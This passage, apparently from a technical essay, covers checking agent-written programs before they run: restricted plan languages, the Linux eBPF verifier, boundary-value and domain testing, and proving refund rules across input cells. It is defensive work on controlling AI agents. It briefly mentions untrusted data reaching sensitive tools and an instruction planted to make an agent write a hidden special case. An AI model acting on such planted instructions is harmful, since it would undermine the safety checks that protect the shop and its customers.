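The refund program translates easily into SPA's language. Each condition can make only one comparison, so the `and` becomes two nested conditions, each with its own refusal step. The language has no arithmetic, so if the shop deducted a 10% restocking fee from refunds, it would have to provide a tool that calculates the fee. The plan also can't keep a running total of its refunds, because variables set inside a loop are not available afterwards. If a tool call fails, the interpreter ends the run, which rules out retries but also avoids the many paths they would create.

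It is hard to say how many tasks agents fail because of these limits. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and it completed 53% of the tasks, but no test let the same model write ordinary code for comparison. With extra checks that block untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools, it completed 29%. The language was the same both times, so the drop comes from the checks. The model had only one attempt at each plan, and an invalid plan counted as a failure.

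ControlsDSL avoids the problem of list length. One of its checks requires that no rule in a firewall's list admit traffic from every address on the internet. However long the list is, either every rule is safe or some rule isn't. ControlsDSL lists these as two cases and uses seven more to describe what makes a rule or an address range safe. Alair and colleagues prove that every valid input matches one of the listed cases and that the case correctly predicts the result.

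The number of scenarios can still grow exponentially with the complexity of a check, but it rarely does. Across 397 checks in production, the 86 translated ones have a median of 6 main scenarios, and the 311 written directly in ControlsDSL have a median of 5. The largest has 179. The restriction works because a check only returns a verdict. A refund program, by contrast, makes tool calls for each order, and a rule about the total refunded depends on all of them, so knowing only that some order gets a refund would not be enough to judge the trace.

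No language can help when the task's instructions appear only during the run, as in "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them", an example from Piet and colleagues. They found no such task in WebArena, where missing tools were a bigger obstacle. For example, the existing programming interface of its discussion forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. However, the programs they had in mind could be ordinary Python, so some WebArena tasks might not fit a language without arithmetic.

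### The Linux kernel's verifier

Since 2014, Linux has explored the paths of untrusted code before loading it. Its eBPF system lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program could overwrite the kernel's memory, so a *verifier* examines each one first. According to the Linux kernel's *eBPF verifier* documentation, the verifier starts at the first instruction and simulates the program along its possible paths. It rejects the program if any path could, for instance, read memory outside the permitted range.

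The verifier tracks the range of values that each register (a slot that holds one number or address) could contain, rather than using test values. If a register holds something from 5 to 15 and the program branches on whether it is over 10, the verifier follows one path with 11 to 15 and another with 5 to 10. It also tracks which individual bits have known values. Correctly calculated ranges include every value that occurs, but they can also include values that never occur, so the verifier may reject a safe program.

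The verifier has a limit of one million instructions across all the paths it explores. It originally rejected every loop, and the kernel documentation still mentions a step that disallows them. According to *state pruning timeline* (2026), the kernel has supported bounded loops since version 5.3 in 2019. The verifier follows such a loop one iteration at a time, so a body of 20 instructions that runs 50,000 times can reach the limit, and the verifier then rejects the program. This bound is stronger than an assumed one because the kernel never runs a program that the verifier couldn't finish exploring.

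Following every path separately would quickly exhaust the budget, so the verifier skips some, which is called *pruning*. The verifier saves the state it has computed at certain points in the program. If a later path reaches the same point and all its possible values fall within a saved state that already passed, the verifier stops following that path. The timeline in the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) dates pruning to three days after the verifier's first version.

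In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a program puts a random number in register `r0` and zero in `r1`. If `r0` isn't zero, the program sets it to one. It then copies `r1` into `r0` and exits. Two paths reach the copy with different values in `r0`, but the copy overwrites them. The verifier detects that only `r1` affects the rest of the program, so it treats the two states as equivalent and follows the rest once. When many branches in a row leave no differences that affect later code, the work grows with the number of branches instead of doubling at each one.

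A checker for the refund loop could merge paths in the same way after each order, but it would also have to compare the monitor's state. If one path has refunded 90,000 cents and another nothing, the program's variables may have the same values on both, but only the first path is close to exceeding the total limit.

The verifier rejects some safe programs in practice. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives a two-line example that reads a network queue's number and adds one to it. The source code is correct, but if the programmer compiles it without optimisation, the verifier reports an invalid memory access. The error message shows the instruction where verification failed, but the verifier lost the information it needed at an earlier instruction, so the programmer has to reconstruct what happened from a log. An agent that repairs its program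 after a rejection would face the same problem.

Impossible paths can cause rejections too. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a register whose known bits show that it holds exactly 15, while its recorded range is 0 to 15. A branch for values up to 10 is impossible, but an older version of the verifier checked only the range and followed the branch. Combining the two records then gave a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier detected the contradiction but, instead of abandoning the path, reset the register to "any value" and continued, so it could reject the program for something that would never happen.

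The kernel has had faults of this kind for more than three years. In one incident, the networking software Cilium could not load valid programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost connectivity. Vishwanathan and colleagues add a quick test for contradictions after each branch, so the verifier can drop impossible paths immediately. The test increases verification time by 1.48% on average, and the kernel has adopted its central function.

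The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs, which is worse. In the security flaw CVE-2020-8835, it calculated the wrong ranges for some 32-bit operations, so an accepted program could read and write kernel memory out of bounds. In CVE-2023-2163, it pruned unsafe paths because it treated them as equivalent to ones it had already accepted, which again gave attackers access to kernel memory.

The Agni project has since proved that the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations are sound in kernel versions up to 7.1-rc1. The proof covers only how the verifier tracks values, so it does not rule out another mistake in pruning. A checker for agent-written programs could make the same kind of mistake if it skips paths. Its developers can at least compare its results with and without pruning on programs small enough to explore in full.

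## Choosing the test values for each branch

The refund program has five paths but 54,901,098 possible orders. Instead of running every order, the checker can run a much smaller set that still reaches every path and both sides of every threshold in the rules. It can find most of the values by reading the comparisons in the program and the rules.

### From comparisons to values

The procedure has six steps:

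1. Collect every comparison in the program and in the rules.
2. If an input has only a few possible values, such as the order's status, list them all.
3. For each numeric threshold, take the threshold itself and the values just below and just above it.
4. Add the smallest and largest values that the input can have.
5. If a comparison involves a computed value or several inputs, ask a solver for inputs that land on its boundary and on either side of it.
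6. Combine the values, and discard a combination only if someone can show that it never occurs.

The refund program compares the status with "lost" and "delivered", the age with 30 and the amount with 10,000. The approval rule also compares the refund with 10,000. The test values are therefore three statuses, five ages (0, 29, 30, 31 and 365 days) and five amounts (0, 9,999, 10,000, 10,001 and 50,000 cents).

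Taking both neighbours works whichever comparison operator the agent wrote. Whether the code tests for less than, at most, equal to or more than 10,000, at least one of the three values passes and at least one fails. The ends of the range can help find limits that appear in neither the code nor the rules. For example, when an order of 0 cents is lost, the program calls `refund` for 0 cents. Neither rule forbids that, but the shop may want to check whether its payment service accepts it.

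A checker that searches the code only for operators such as `<=` will miss comparisons written in other ways. For example, `min(order.amount, 10_000)` compares the amount with 10,000, and `if order.note:` tests whether the note is empty.

Step 5 is necessary because the number in the code may not be the threshold for the input. Suppose the agent's code deducts a fee of 500 cents from delivered orders but not from lost ones, then tests whether the payout is at most 10,000. The threshold for the amount in that one test is 10,500 for delivered orders and 10,000 for lost ones. The checker has to express the payout in terms of the amount on each path, as symbolic execution does, and then solve for the amount.

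Step 6 has to check all the conditions together, because checking them two at a time can miss a conflict. *Constraint-based reachability* (Gotlieb, Denmat and Lazaar, 2013) gives an example with three numbers, each either 1 or 2, that must all differ, which is possible for any two of them but not for all three. The paper's method for generating test data with constraint solvers isn't guaranteed to finish, so a checker that uses such a method needs a time limit and has to record any combination that exceeds it as undecided.

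All 75 of the refund program's combinations are possible. If the age counted days since delivery, and `get_order` always returned 0 for orders that never arrived, the checker could drop 40 of them, but it would have to record that behavior of `get_order` as an assumption.

### The 75 runs

The finite set of inputs on which the checker runs the program is the *scope*. For the refund program it has 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 orders. With the stand-in and the monitor already in place, the check is short:

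```python
from collections import namedtuple
from functools import partial
from itertools import product

Order = namedtuple("Order", "status age amount")

STATUSES = ["lost", "delivered", "shipped"]
AGES = [0, 29, 30, 31, 365]
AMOUNTS = [0, 9_999, 10_000, 10_001, 50_000]

def run(order):
    tools = StandIn({
        "get_order": [order],
        "refund": ["done"],
        "ask_human": ["approved"],
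        "send_refusal": ["done"],
    }, max_calls=10)
    for name in tools.script:
        globals()[name] = partial(tools.call, name)
    handle_refund("A-1")
    return first_violation(tools.trace)

orders = [Order(*values) for values in product(STATUSES, AGES, AMOUNTS)]
failures = [order for order in orders if run(order)]
```

Afterwards `failures` contains ten orders:

| Status | Age in days | Amount in cents | Runs | What the program does | Breaks the approval rule? |
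|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost | all five | 0, 9,999, 10,000 | 15 | refunds the full amount | no |
| lost | all five | 10,001, 50,000 | 10 | refunds the full amount | **yes** |
| delivered | 0, 29, 30 | 0, 9,999, 10,000 | 9 | refunds the full amount | no |
| delivered | 0, 29, 30 | 10,001, 50,000 | 6 | hands the case to a human | no |
| delivered | 31, 365 | all five | 10 | sends a refusal | no |
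| shipped | all five | all five | 25 | sends a refusal | no |

All ten failures are lost orders over 10,000 cents, and they occur at every age, so age does not affect the fault. They represent 14,640,000 of the possible orders. No run breaks the amount rule.

The agent can repair the program by adding the missing test to the first branch:

```python
    if order.status == "lost":
        if order.amount <= 10_000:
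            refund(order_id, order.amount)
        else:
            ask_human(order_id)
```

After a repair, the checker has to collect the comparisons again, because the repair can introduce a new threshold. This one doesn't, so the checker can reuse the same 75 orders. They now produce 24 refunds, 16 cases for a human and 35 refusals, with no violations.

These runs assume every tool call succeeds. If `get_order` can fail, that adds one run. If the second call can also time out, each of the 75 orders needs another run, which makes 151 in all. A program that acted on the answer from `ask_human` would also need runs where the human refuses approval.

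### Why boundaries matter

Values next to the threshold can reveal errors that typical amounts miss. For example, 5,000 and 24,000 cents would both give correct results even if the agent had typed 12,000 instead of 10,000. *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis*, by Zhao, Lyu and Min, shows that dividing the inputs into groups and testing a value from each is relatively ineffective at catching small shifts in a boundary.

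Lee White and Edward Cohen developed *domain testing* to catch such shifts. White, Cohen and Steven Zeil explain it in a paper reprinted in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983). A path's domain is the set of inputs that follow the path, and each comparison along the path contributes one piece of the domain's border. The tester places ON points on the border and OFF points a small distance away, on the side whose domain doesn't include the border. For `amount <= 10_000`, the ON point is 10,000 and the OFF point is 10,001.

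With two inputs the border is a line, and the strategy uses two ON points with an OFF point between them. Suppose the approval limit applies to the amount plus the shipping fee, both of which the shop refunds, but the agent compares only the amount with 10,000. The program's border is then at an amount of 10,000 whatever the fee. The tester might choose:

- an amount of 10,000 with no shipping fee (ON)
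- an amount of 10,001 with a fee of 500 (OFF)
- an amount of 10,000 with a fee of 1,000 (ON)

The program handles the first two correctly. In the third it pays out 11,000 cents without approval, which exposes the mistake. If all three points had given the right result, the correct border would have to lie between the OFF point and each of the ON points, so the program's border could be off by no more than the small distance the tester chose. The tester never needs to see a correct program. The number of points for a path grows only in proportion to the number of inputs and comparisons.

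The argument relies on six assumptions. The first is that no test point takes the wrong path and produces the right output by coincidence. Suppose delivered orders over 20 days old should lose 10% of their refund, but the agent typed 25 days instead of 20. An order of 0 cents gets a refund of 0 on either path, so testing with it can't reveal the error.

The second assumption is that the program isn't missing a comparison it needs. White and his co-authors regard this limitation as inherent to testing, and the refund program has this fault. Path 1 has no border at 10,000 cents, so domain testing based on the program alone would give us no reason to try a large lost order. Here the approval rule supplies the missing threshold. But if the shop has an exception for gift cards that is in neither the program nor the written rules, the six steps won't produce a test for it.

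The other four assumptions simplify the method:

- Each piece of border comes from a single comparison. Treating the two parts of an `and` separately takes care of this.
- The paths on either side of a border do different things. Old delivered orders and shipped orders both get a refusal, so a program could confuse them without any change in the traces, but this can't break either refund rule.
- Borders are straight. A test such as `price * quantity <= 10_000` has a curved border and may need many more points.
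- Inputs are continuous, which lets the tester put an OFF point as close to the border as necessary. Amounts in whole cents aren't continuous, but no amount lies between 10,000 and 10,001 either. White and his co-authors found that this assumption causes trouble only when a domain is about as small as the gap between neighbouring values.

Domain testing also requires someone who can decide whether each output is correct. The monitor checks only the two rules. If the agent types 9,000 instead of 10,000, the program interrupts a human more often than necessary, and if it types 40 days instead of 30, the shop pays refunds it doesn't owe. Neither mistake breaks a rule, so the checker reports nothing, no matter how well it chooses its test values.

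### Strings, lists and sequences of calls

Test values are easiest to choose for numbers. In FCP, the system that Shashank describes, the scope for whole-number inputs is much like the one above, but it also includes constants from the original request, a block of consecutive values and some random ones. It still matters where the values fall. One test request asked for a checkout function with free shipping from $50 and required that adding items never lower the total. These requirements conflict, because a cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while a cart worth $50.00 costs $50.00. One of FCP's searches missed the conflict because none of its candidate values was on the threshold. Another search, which tried pairs of neighbouring boundary values, found it in 17 to 65 seconds, before any code existed.

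Strings have far too many values for a list of neighbours. There are about 10<sup>42</sup> strings of 20 ASCII characters, and the important conditions concern both their length and their content. Suppose a manager can approve a large refund in advance by issuing a code of eight digits from 0 to 9, and the program accepts a code if `len(code) == 8 and code.isdigit()`. FCP would turn the conditions in the rules into cases:

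- For a comparison between two whole numbers, the difference is −1, 0 or 1. Here the code has seven, eight or nine characters.
- Any other condition is either true or false. Here the code consists only of digits, or it doesn't.
- For each length that the rules mention, the string has exactly that length.

FCP then uses the solver Z3 to find an input that fits each case, once with no further condition and once for each rule with that rule's trigger added, such as a refund over 10,000 cents. Without the trigger, Z3 could satisfy "seven characters" with an order of 0 cents, to which the approval rule doesn't apply. Two rules and ten cases require 30 solver queries. If the conditions leave characters open, FCP picks them at random from a small alphabet that includes the characters in the rules and the code and one from each character class.

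Next, FCP adds the inputs that are one edit away from those the solver produces. For the code `40718263`, these include `4071826`, `407182635` and `4071826x`, none of which is valid. FCP also adds all very short strings and some random ones.

Lists work the same way, but their rules often depend on a computed value. Testing the cap of 100,000 cents on total refunds requires a list whose refunds add up to 100,001. If the solver can choose the total freely, it can pair that total with any list. FCP therefore solves such cases a second time and requires the outputs to follow from the inputs according to the rules. It might then produce ten orders of 10,000 cents and one of 1 cent.

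When an order has related fields, the checker should vary them together. Suppose `get_order` also returns how much the shop has already refunded, and the program pays out the rest. The approval threshold applies to the difference, so an order of 15,000 cents with 5,000 already refunded is on the boundary, although neither number appears in the rule. If the shop never refunds more than the order's amount, the solver also needs that constraint, or the checker could report violations for orders that never occur.

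Some code keeps state between calls. For example, an object that tracks the day's refunds and stops at 100,000 cents can't reach its limit in one call if each refund is at most 10,000. For each condition, FCP looks for the shortest sequence of calls that makes the condition hold, with every rule satisfied up to that point. Here, that takes ten calls. FCP then adds sequences that differ from this one by a single edit, such as a missing call, along with short and random sequences.

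This selection works well but can miss bugs. Shashank planted eight bugs in each of nine programming tasks, and the scope exposed 71 of the 72. The missed bug was in a rate limiter, which temporarily blocks further attempts after too many in a short time. The faulty version didn't restart the blocking period when someone tried again during it, and every sequence that FCP had derived from the request was at least two edits away from exposing the bug. A proof attempt with the solver later found it with six calls.

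For the programs that FCP could translate into logic, the solver rechecked 1,535 results that had passed on the scope and found that seven were false. Three concerned the rate limiter. The other four concerned a function that hides most digits of a card number, where the scope of 131,613 calls didn't include the strings that caused the failures. One faulty version used Python's `isdigit`, which also accepts superscript digits. The approval check above has the same fault and would accept `1234567²`.

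### How many combinations to run

The checker can skip some combinations of the chosen values. It could use each value at least once, which takes only five runs for the refund program. *Pairwise selection* is a compromise in which every pair of values from different lists appears together in at least one run. Random selection ignores the lists and draws from all possible orders.

Two faults show the difference. The first is the original, in which the program refunds large lost orders. In the second, the agent repairs the lost branch but types 10,001 instead of 10,000 in the delivered branch, the mistake that only 31 possible orders reveal. The new constant adds 10,002 to the list of amounts, so there are 90 combinations.

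| Selection | Runs for the first fault | Does it find the fault? | Runs for the second fault | Does it find the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 75 | Yes, in 10 runs | 90 | Yes, in 3 runs |
| Each value at least once | 5 | Only by luck | 6 | Only by luck |
| Every pair of values | 25 | Yes | 30 | Only by luck |
| Random orders | 75 | Almost certainly | 90 | About 1 chance in 20,000 |

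Using each value once can miss the first fault because the only lost order may be for 0 cents. Pairwise selection always finds it, since "lost" must appear with 10,001 at least once. But pairwise selection can miss the second fault, which depends on three inputs, because the set may include a delivered order of 10,001 cents only at an age of 31 days. Random selection is good at finding the first fault, which affects more than a quarter of all orders, but very bad at finding the second.

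Pairwise selection is reasonable if most failures depend on few inputs. JMP, a maker of statistics software, cites 2004 work by Kuhn and colleagues on its community blog as evidence that they do. In the same post, JMP warns that many tests may fail at once in a system that nobody has tested before, and a program that an agent has just written is normally untested. For a safety rule, though, one missed combination may be the one that breaks the rule, so the checker should run every combination if it can.

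For small programs, the checker can usually run every combination of test values. A program that looks at two orders at once has 75<sup>2</sup> = 5,625 combinations, which take less than six seconds at a millisecond each. With ten orders there are more than 10<sup>18</sup>, so the checker has to use the solver instead to find inputs for each path and each side of the rule's thresholds. Pairwise and random runs can still help find bugs early, but a clean result from them only means that those tests passed.

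### What a language model may contribute

A language model can safely propose test values because the checker can run the program on each one and record which path it takes, so a useless value wastes only one run.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, tested 14 models on 509 paths through solutions to competitive programming problems. For each path, a model had to produce an input that follows it exactly. The paths averaged 103 branch decisions, and the best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6% of them. Models could help with Python code that existing symbolic execution tools can't handle.

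The models did much worse at recognizing infeasible paths. In a second test, they classified 2,010 paths as valid, infeasible, or valid until a division by zero. On infeasible paths, no model reached an F1 score of 0.4. (F1 is 1 if a model finds all the infeasible paths and flags no others.) DeepSeek-R1 found 96.5% of them, but only 18.4% of the paths it called infeasible really were. A checker that relied on its answers would discard more than four feasible paths for each infeasible one, and most of the discarded paths would trigger the division by zero. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher. But a checker that wrongly treats a path as infeasible skips the run that could have exposed the mistake, so it should accept a claim of infeasibility only with a solver's proof.

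Models can also help find cases that a list of comparisons doesn't contain. Tambon and Papadakis, in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, warn that a model asked directly for inputs may concentrate on common cases and miss edge cases. Their system, TRAILS, has a model divide the specification into scenarios and then asks for inputs for each. A model that read the shop's policy this way might propose a gift-card order even though the program never mentions gift cards.

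TRAILS aims to use few resources to estimate whether code is correct, and two of its shortcuts would be dangerous in a safety check. It discards inputs that still crash the program after attempts to repair them, although a crash halfway through a series of refunds may be what the shop needs to know about. Within each scenario, it also removes inputs that execute the same lines of code, so it could keep the harmless lost order of 4,000 cents and drop the one of 24,000 cents.

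Ordinary code, not the model, should determine when the list is complete. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of software testing, describes an adequacy criterion as a stopping rule that determines when there has been enough testing. To apply such a rule here, the code collects the comparisons from the program and the monitor, then checks that every required case has either a run or a proof that it can't occur. If any case has neither, the list is incomplete.

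## When one run per case proves the rule, and when it does not

The shop can use a complete list of cases to choose which orders to run. How the cases divide up the inputs determines whether a clean result also covers the orders that nobody ran.

### The result and its proof

Let *V*(*x*) be the monitor's verdict on the run with input *x*, either "pass" or "fail". Suppose there are finitely many cells *C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>*n*</sub> such that:

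1. every possible input belongs to at least one cell, and
2. within each cell, *V* is the same for all inputs.

A tester picks one input from each cell and runs the program on it. The rule then holds for every possible input if and only if all *n* runs pass.

To prove this, suppose first that the rule holds for every input. Then it holds for the *n* chosen inputs, so all *n* runs pass. Conversely, suppose all *n* runs pass, and let *x* be any input. By condition 1, *x* belongs to some cell *C*<sub>*i*</sub>. The run on the input chosen from that cell passed, so by condition 2, *V*(*x*) is "pass".

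The notation *V*(*x*) assumes that the same input always produces the same trace. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, remark that an erratic or "diabolic" system may pass a set of tests and fail later. Determinism prohibits two runs on the same input from producing different traces, and black-box tests can't verify a prohibition. Torabi Dashti and Basin therefore recommend either establishing determinism from the code or reporting it as an untested assumption next to the results.

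Condition 1 is fairly easy to meet. Every run follows some path, so a complete list of paths covers all the inputs. Condition 2 is much harder, because someone has to show that the untested inputs in a case would get the same verdict as the tested one.

### Why paths are not enough

The refund program's five paths don't meet condition 2. On path 1, 14,640,000 of the 18,300,366 orders break the approval rule and the others don't. If the checker happens to run path 1 on a lost order of 5,000 cents, all five paths pass.

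Cutting every path at the rule's threshold of 10,000 cents gives eight cells. Paths 2 and 3 already lie on one side of it, and the other three paths split in two:

| Cell | Orders in the cell | Order that the checker runs | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| lost, at most 10,000 cents | 3,660,366 | 5,000 cents, 10 days | pass |
| lost, over 10,000 cents | 14,640,000 | 24,000 cents, 10 days | **fail** |
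| delivered, at most 30 days, at most 10,000 cents | 310,031 | 5,000 cents, 10 days | pass |
| delivered, at most 30 days, over 10,000 cents | 1,240,000 | 24,000 cents, 10 days | pass |
| delivered, over 30 days, at most 10,000 cents | 3,350,335 | 5,000 cents, 100 days | pass |
| delivered, over 30 days, over 10,000 cents | 13,400,000 | 24,000 cents, 100 days | pass |
| shipped, at most 10,000 cents | 3,660,366 | 5,000 cents, 10 days | pass |
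| shipped, over 10,000 cents | 14,640,000 | 24,000 cents, 10 days | pass |

Eight runs are now enough to decide whether the approval rule holds for all 54,901,098 orders. After the agent repairs the lost branch, the same eight orders all pass, which proves the rule. The 75 runs in the previous section are still useful because their boundary values can expose a mistake in how someone drew the cells.

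The monitor is also a program, with branches such as `cents > 10_000`. A general way for a checker to find cells that meet condition 2 is therefore to treat the agent's program and the monitor as one longer program and use its paths as cells. All inputs that follow the same path get the same results from the monitor's comparisons, so they get the same verdict. If every tool call succeeds and the human always approves, the original refund program followed by the monitor has six feasible paths. There are fewer than eight because the monitor compares amounts only when it reads a refund, so orders that end in a refusal don't need the extra cut.

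### When the program computes the refund

The table's cuts work because the program refunds the order's amount unchanged. Suppose the agent decides to compensate customers for lost orders by adding 10%, rounded down to a whole cent:

```python
    if order.status == "lost":
        refund(order_id, order.amount * 110 // 100)
```

The approval rule still has its threshold at 10,000 cents, but that is now a threshold for the refund, and the amount reaches it earlier:

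| Amount of the lost order | Refund | Amount rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 | holds | holds |
| 10 to 9,091 | 11 to 10,000 | **broken** | holds |
| 9,092 to 50,000 | 10,001 to 55,000 | **broken** | **broken** |

For amounts below 10 cents, the extra 10% is less than a cent and is lost in rounding. From 10 cents up, the refund exceeds the amount. The approval rule, which used to fail from 10,001 cents, now fails from 9,092 cents.

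This could mislead a checker that keeps the old cells. Suppose the agent also sends lost orders over 10,000 cents to a human, and so pays the bonus only on smaller ones. If the checker tests the cell "lost, at most 10,000 cents" with an order of 5 cents, the refund is 5 cents and every cell passes. But 9,991 of the 10,001 amounts in that cell break the amount rule. A boundary value of 9,999 would have exposed the fault here, but a boundary value of the wrong cell might not.

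The correct cuts are at 10 and 9,092, but neither number appears in the program or the rules. Treating the program and monitor as one program finds both cuts automatically, because the combined program's path conditions are conditions on the order.

### Rules and formulas that need only a few runs

One run per path is enough if a rule concerns only which tools the program calls and in what order. The path fixes the sequence of calls, so every run on it gets the same verdict. For example, five runs prove the rule "Never call `refund` before `get_order`" for the refund program. This assumes that the code names each tool directly, so that an input can't choose the tool, and that the rule doesn't depend on arguments or answers. One run per path isn't enough for the approval rule, which depends on how large the refund is and what the human answered.

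One test value can also be enough for an argument that the program only passes along. All the runs so far used the order number `A-1`, although the shop has many. This is enough because the program never compares order numbers or calculates with them, and the monitor only checks whether two of them are equal. Using a different order number would change the trace but not the verdict. This property is called data independence, and it would no longer hold if the agent added a special case for order numbers that begin with `B`.

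Some calculations also allow a finite test. An *affine* function adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a constant, and may add another constant. Suppose one path refunds

`order.amount + order.shipping - order.voucher`

and its inputs are an amount from 0 to 9,000 cents, a shipping fee from 0 to 1,500 and a voucher from 0 to 2,000. These ranges form a box with eight corners. Any point in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and an affine function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its corner values. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so if the refund is at most 10,000 at all eight corners, it is at most 10,000 everywhere. Here one corner fails: an amount of 9,000 with a shipping fee of 1,500 and no voucher gives a refund of 10,500. The other seven corners are below the limit, so a tester who tried only some of them could miss the fault.

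The corner test rests on several assumptions:

- The formula must apply throughout the cell, with exact arithmetic. Suppose the program rounds refunds up to the next whole dollar. Amounts of 0 and 10,000 cents are already whole dollars, so both ends of the range pass the amount rule. But 9,900 of the 10,001 amounts in between and at the ends fail, including 5,001 cents, for which the customer gets 5,100.
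- The rule must set an upper or lower limit. A rule that forbids one value in the middle of the range could fail between corners that pass.
- The cell must be a box or another convex shape whose corners the checker knows. With *n* inputs a box has 2<sup>*n*</sup> corners, so this gets expensive, although the signs in the formula usually show which corner is the worst.

Polynomials allow a similar test, which William Howden developed in the late 1970s as *algebraic testing*. It uses the fact that two polynomials of degree at most *d* in one variable are identical if they agree at *d* + 1 different points. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most *d*, which can't have *d* + 1 zeros unless it is zero everywhere.

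Suppose the shop compensates customers for late deliveries with 100 cents for the first day, another 200 for the second, another 300 for the third and so on. For *t* days this comes to 50*t*<sup>2</sup> + 50*t* cents, but the agent writes `100 * t * t`. Both formulas give 0 for *t* = 0 and 100 for *t* = 1, so tests on those two values would pass. On the third test, with *t* = 2, the program pays 400 cents instead of 300. If that test had passed as well, the program would have been correct for every *t*.

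To use this method, a checker must know from the program's text that one path computes the result for all values of *t*, and that the result is a polynomial of at most the assumed degree. The correct formula must also be a polynomial of at most that degree. Addition, subtraction and multiplication keep the result a polynomial, while rounding and overflow don't. With *n* inputs and degree at most *d* in each, the checker needs a grid of (*d* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> runs.

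The method proves that two formulas are equal. It doesn't directly prove that a refund stays below a limit, because a polynomial can exceed the limit between two test points. To check the limit, the checker can use the runs to identify the polynomial and then calculate its maximum.

### Assuming that a case is uniform

Testers often assume condition 2 instead of proving it. Gaudel and Le Gall state this assumption precisely for tests of data types, such as a container of numbers. Their specification consists of axioms, one of which is that if *x* and *y* are different, adding *y* to a container doesn't change whether the container includes *x*.

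The *exhaustive test set* contains every axiom with every combination of concrete values. An implementation is correct exactly when it passes all of these tests, provided that it is deterministic, has no hidden state that affects its results, produces values only through the specified operations and offers a way to compare those values. The exhaustive set is usually infinite, so the tester divides it into finitely many subsets and runs one test from each. The *uniformity hypothesis* is the assumption that if the implementation passes any one test in a subset, it passes all of them. This is the same as condition 2, since either every test in the subset passes or none does.

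For the axiom above, a tester could check that adding 0 to a container holding 3 doesn't affect whether it includes 1. Under the uniformity hypothesis, if this one test passes, the axiom holds for all pairs of different numbers and all containers. Gaudel and Le Gall weaken this strong assumption by *unfolding*, which replaces a function call with the cases in its definition. Here, the original container is empty, its first number is *x*, or its first number is something else. Each case gets its own test, and the tester can unfold the last one again. Gaudel and Le Gall report that one or two rounds usually give what test engineers consider good coverage.

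A second assumption, the *regularity hypothesis*, is that an implementation that passes all tests up to a certain size also passes the larger ones. Gaudel and Le Gall warn that choosing this size often requires knowing details of the code, such as the length of an array. A tester who stops at ten elements can't expect to find an error in how the program handles a full array of a hundred.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a small example where sampled tests accept a faulty repair. The task is to fix a function that looks up an element in the array (alpha, beta, gamma). For the positions 0, 1 and 2 it should return the element, and for any other position a default value. One proposed repair checks only the upper end of the array. In Python it could look like this:

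```python
def lookup(i):
    if i < 3:
        return ["alpha", "beta", "gamma"][i]
    return "default"
```

The declared inputs are the eight whole numbers from −3 to 4. A checker that tests only 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts the repair, but one that runs all eight inputs rejects it because `lookup(-1)` returns "gamma". Python counts negative positions from the end of the array.

The four tests take each of the two paths through this code twice, so they fail to catch the error for the same reason the refund was missed. The specification has a threshold at 0 that the program lacks. Adding a cut at 0 gives three cells, −3 to −1, 0 to 2, and 3 to 4, and one run in each would have been enough to reject the repair. Lu notes that passing a finite test suite certifies only the condition that the suite tests. This also applies to the eight runs, which do not cover position −4, where this version would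 crash.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Running the code on every input up to a small size removes the need to choose representatives within that size. The reason for stopping there is the *small-scope hypothesis*, popularized by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, that a high proportion of bugs show up on at least one small input. This is weaker than the regularity hypothesis because it allows for some bugs that only larger inputs reveal. Bosque's checker relies on the same idea, called the small-model hypothesis.

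In 2002, Andoni and colleagues evaluated the hypothesis on Java programs that handle complex data structures. They made small changes to the programs to imitate typical mistakes, ran each altered version on all inputs within a fixed scope, and compared the results with the original's. This line of research found that small scopes could expose all the detectable changes. Even smaller scopes executed all the code but missed some of the changes, so a tester who stopped at full code coverage would have stopped too early.

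*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) examines a related assumption for tensor programs, which calculate large arrays of numbers. The hypothesis is that a bug in an optimised program will cause errors in many places in the output, so a checker can find it by comparing a few of those places with the output of a reference program. Of 226 bugs found this way, 213 appeared at every location sampled. The two rarest appeared at about three in a thousand locations and one in a thousand, respectively. On those two programs, a checker that went through the output in order compared 668 and 9,083 locations without finding either bug. A heuristic search found them after 32 and 1,289 comparisons.

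These findings justify testing small cases first and spreading the tests out. They don't make a clean result a proof, because they describe how often bugs were easy to find in particular collections of programs. A certificate concerns one program, and its bug could be one of the rare ones that are hard to find. The risk is higher if someone caused the bug deliberately, for example by planting an instruction that makes an agent write a special case for one amount.

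### Proving the rule for a whole cell

With symbolic execution, the checker no longer has to choose a representative or assume that it is typical, because the solver searches the whole cell for a violation. Take the version of the refund program that pays the 10% bonus on lost orders of at most 10,000 cents. For the amount rule, the question is whether some whole number *a* satisfies

0 ≤ *a* ≤ 10,000 and ⌊110*a* / 100⌋ > *a*

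where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The solver could answer with *a* = 10. Without the bonus there is no solution, so the rule holds for the entire cell.

Showing that the verdict is the same throughout a cell takes much the same reasoning as showing that the rule holds there. Concrete runs are simpler if the thresholds are easy to read from the text, but if the program calculates its values in complicated ways, the checker needs a solver to find the cells and might as well use the solver to check the rule directly.

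FCP does this for a subset of Python. It follows every path through a function and translates the results into formulas for the solver Z3. The subset includes comparisons, loops over a fixed range, helper functions, `min` and `max`, and division by positive constants with rounding down, so FCP could handle the bonus. It rejects code with floating-point numbers, regular expressions or calls to functions outside the subset, because it would have to approximate them.

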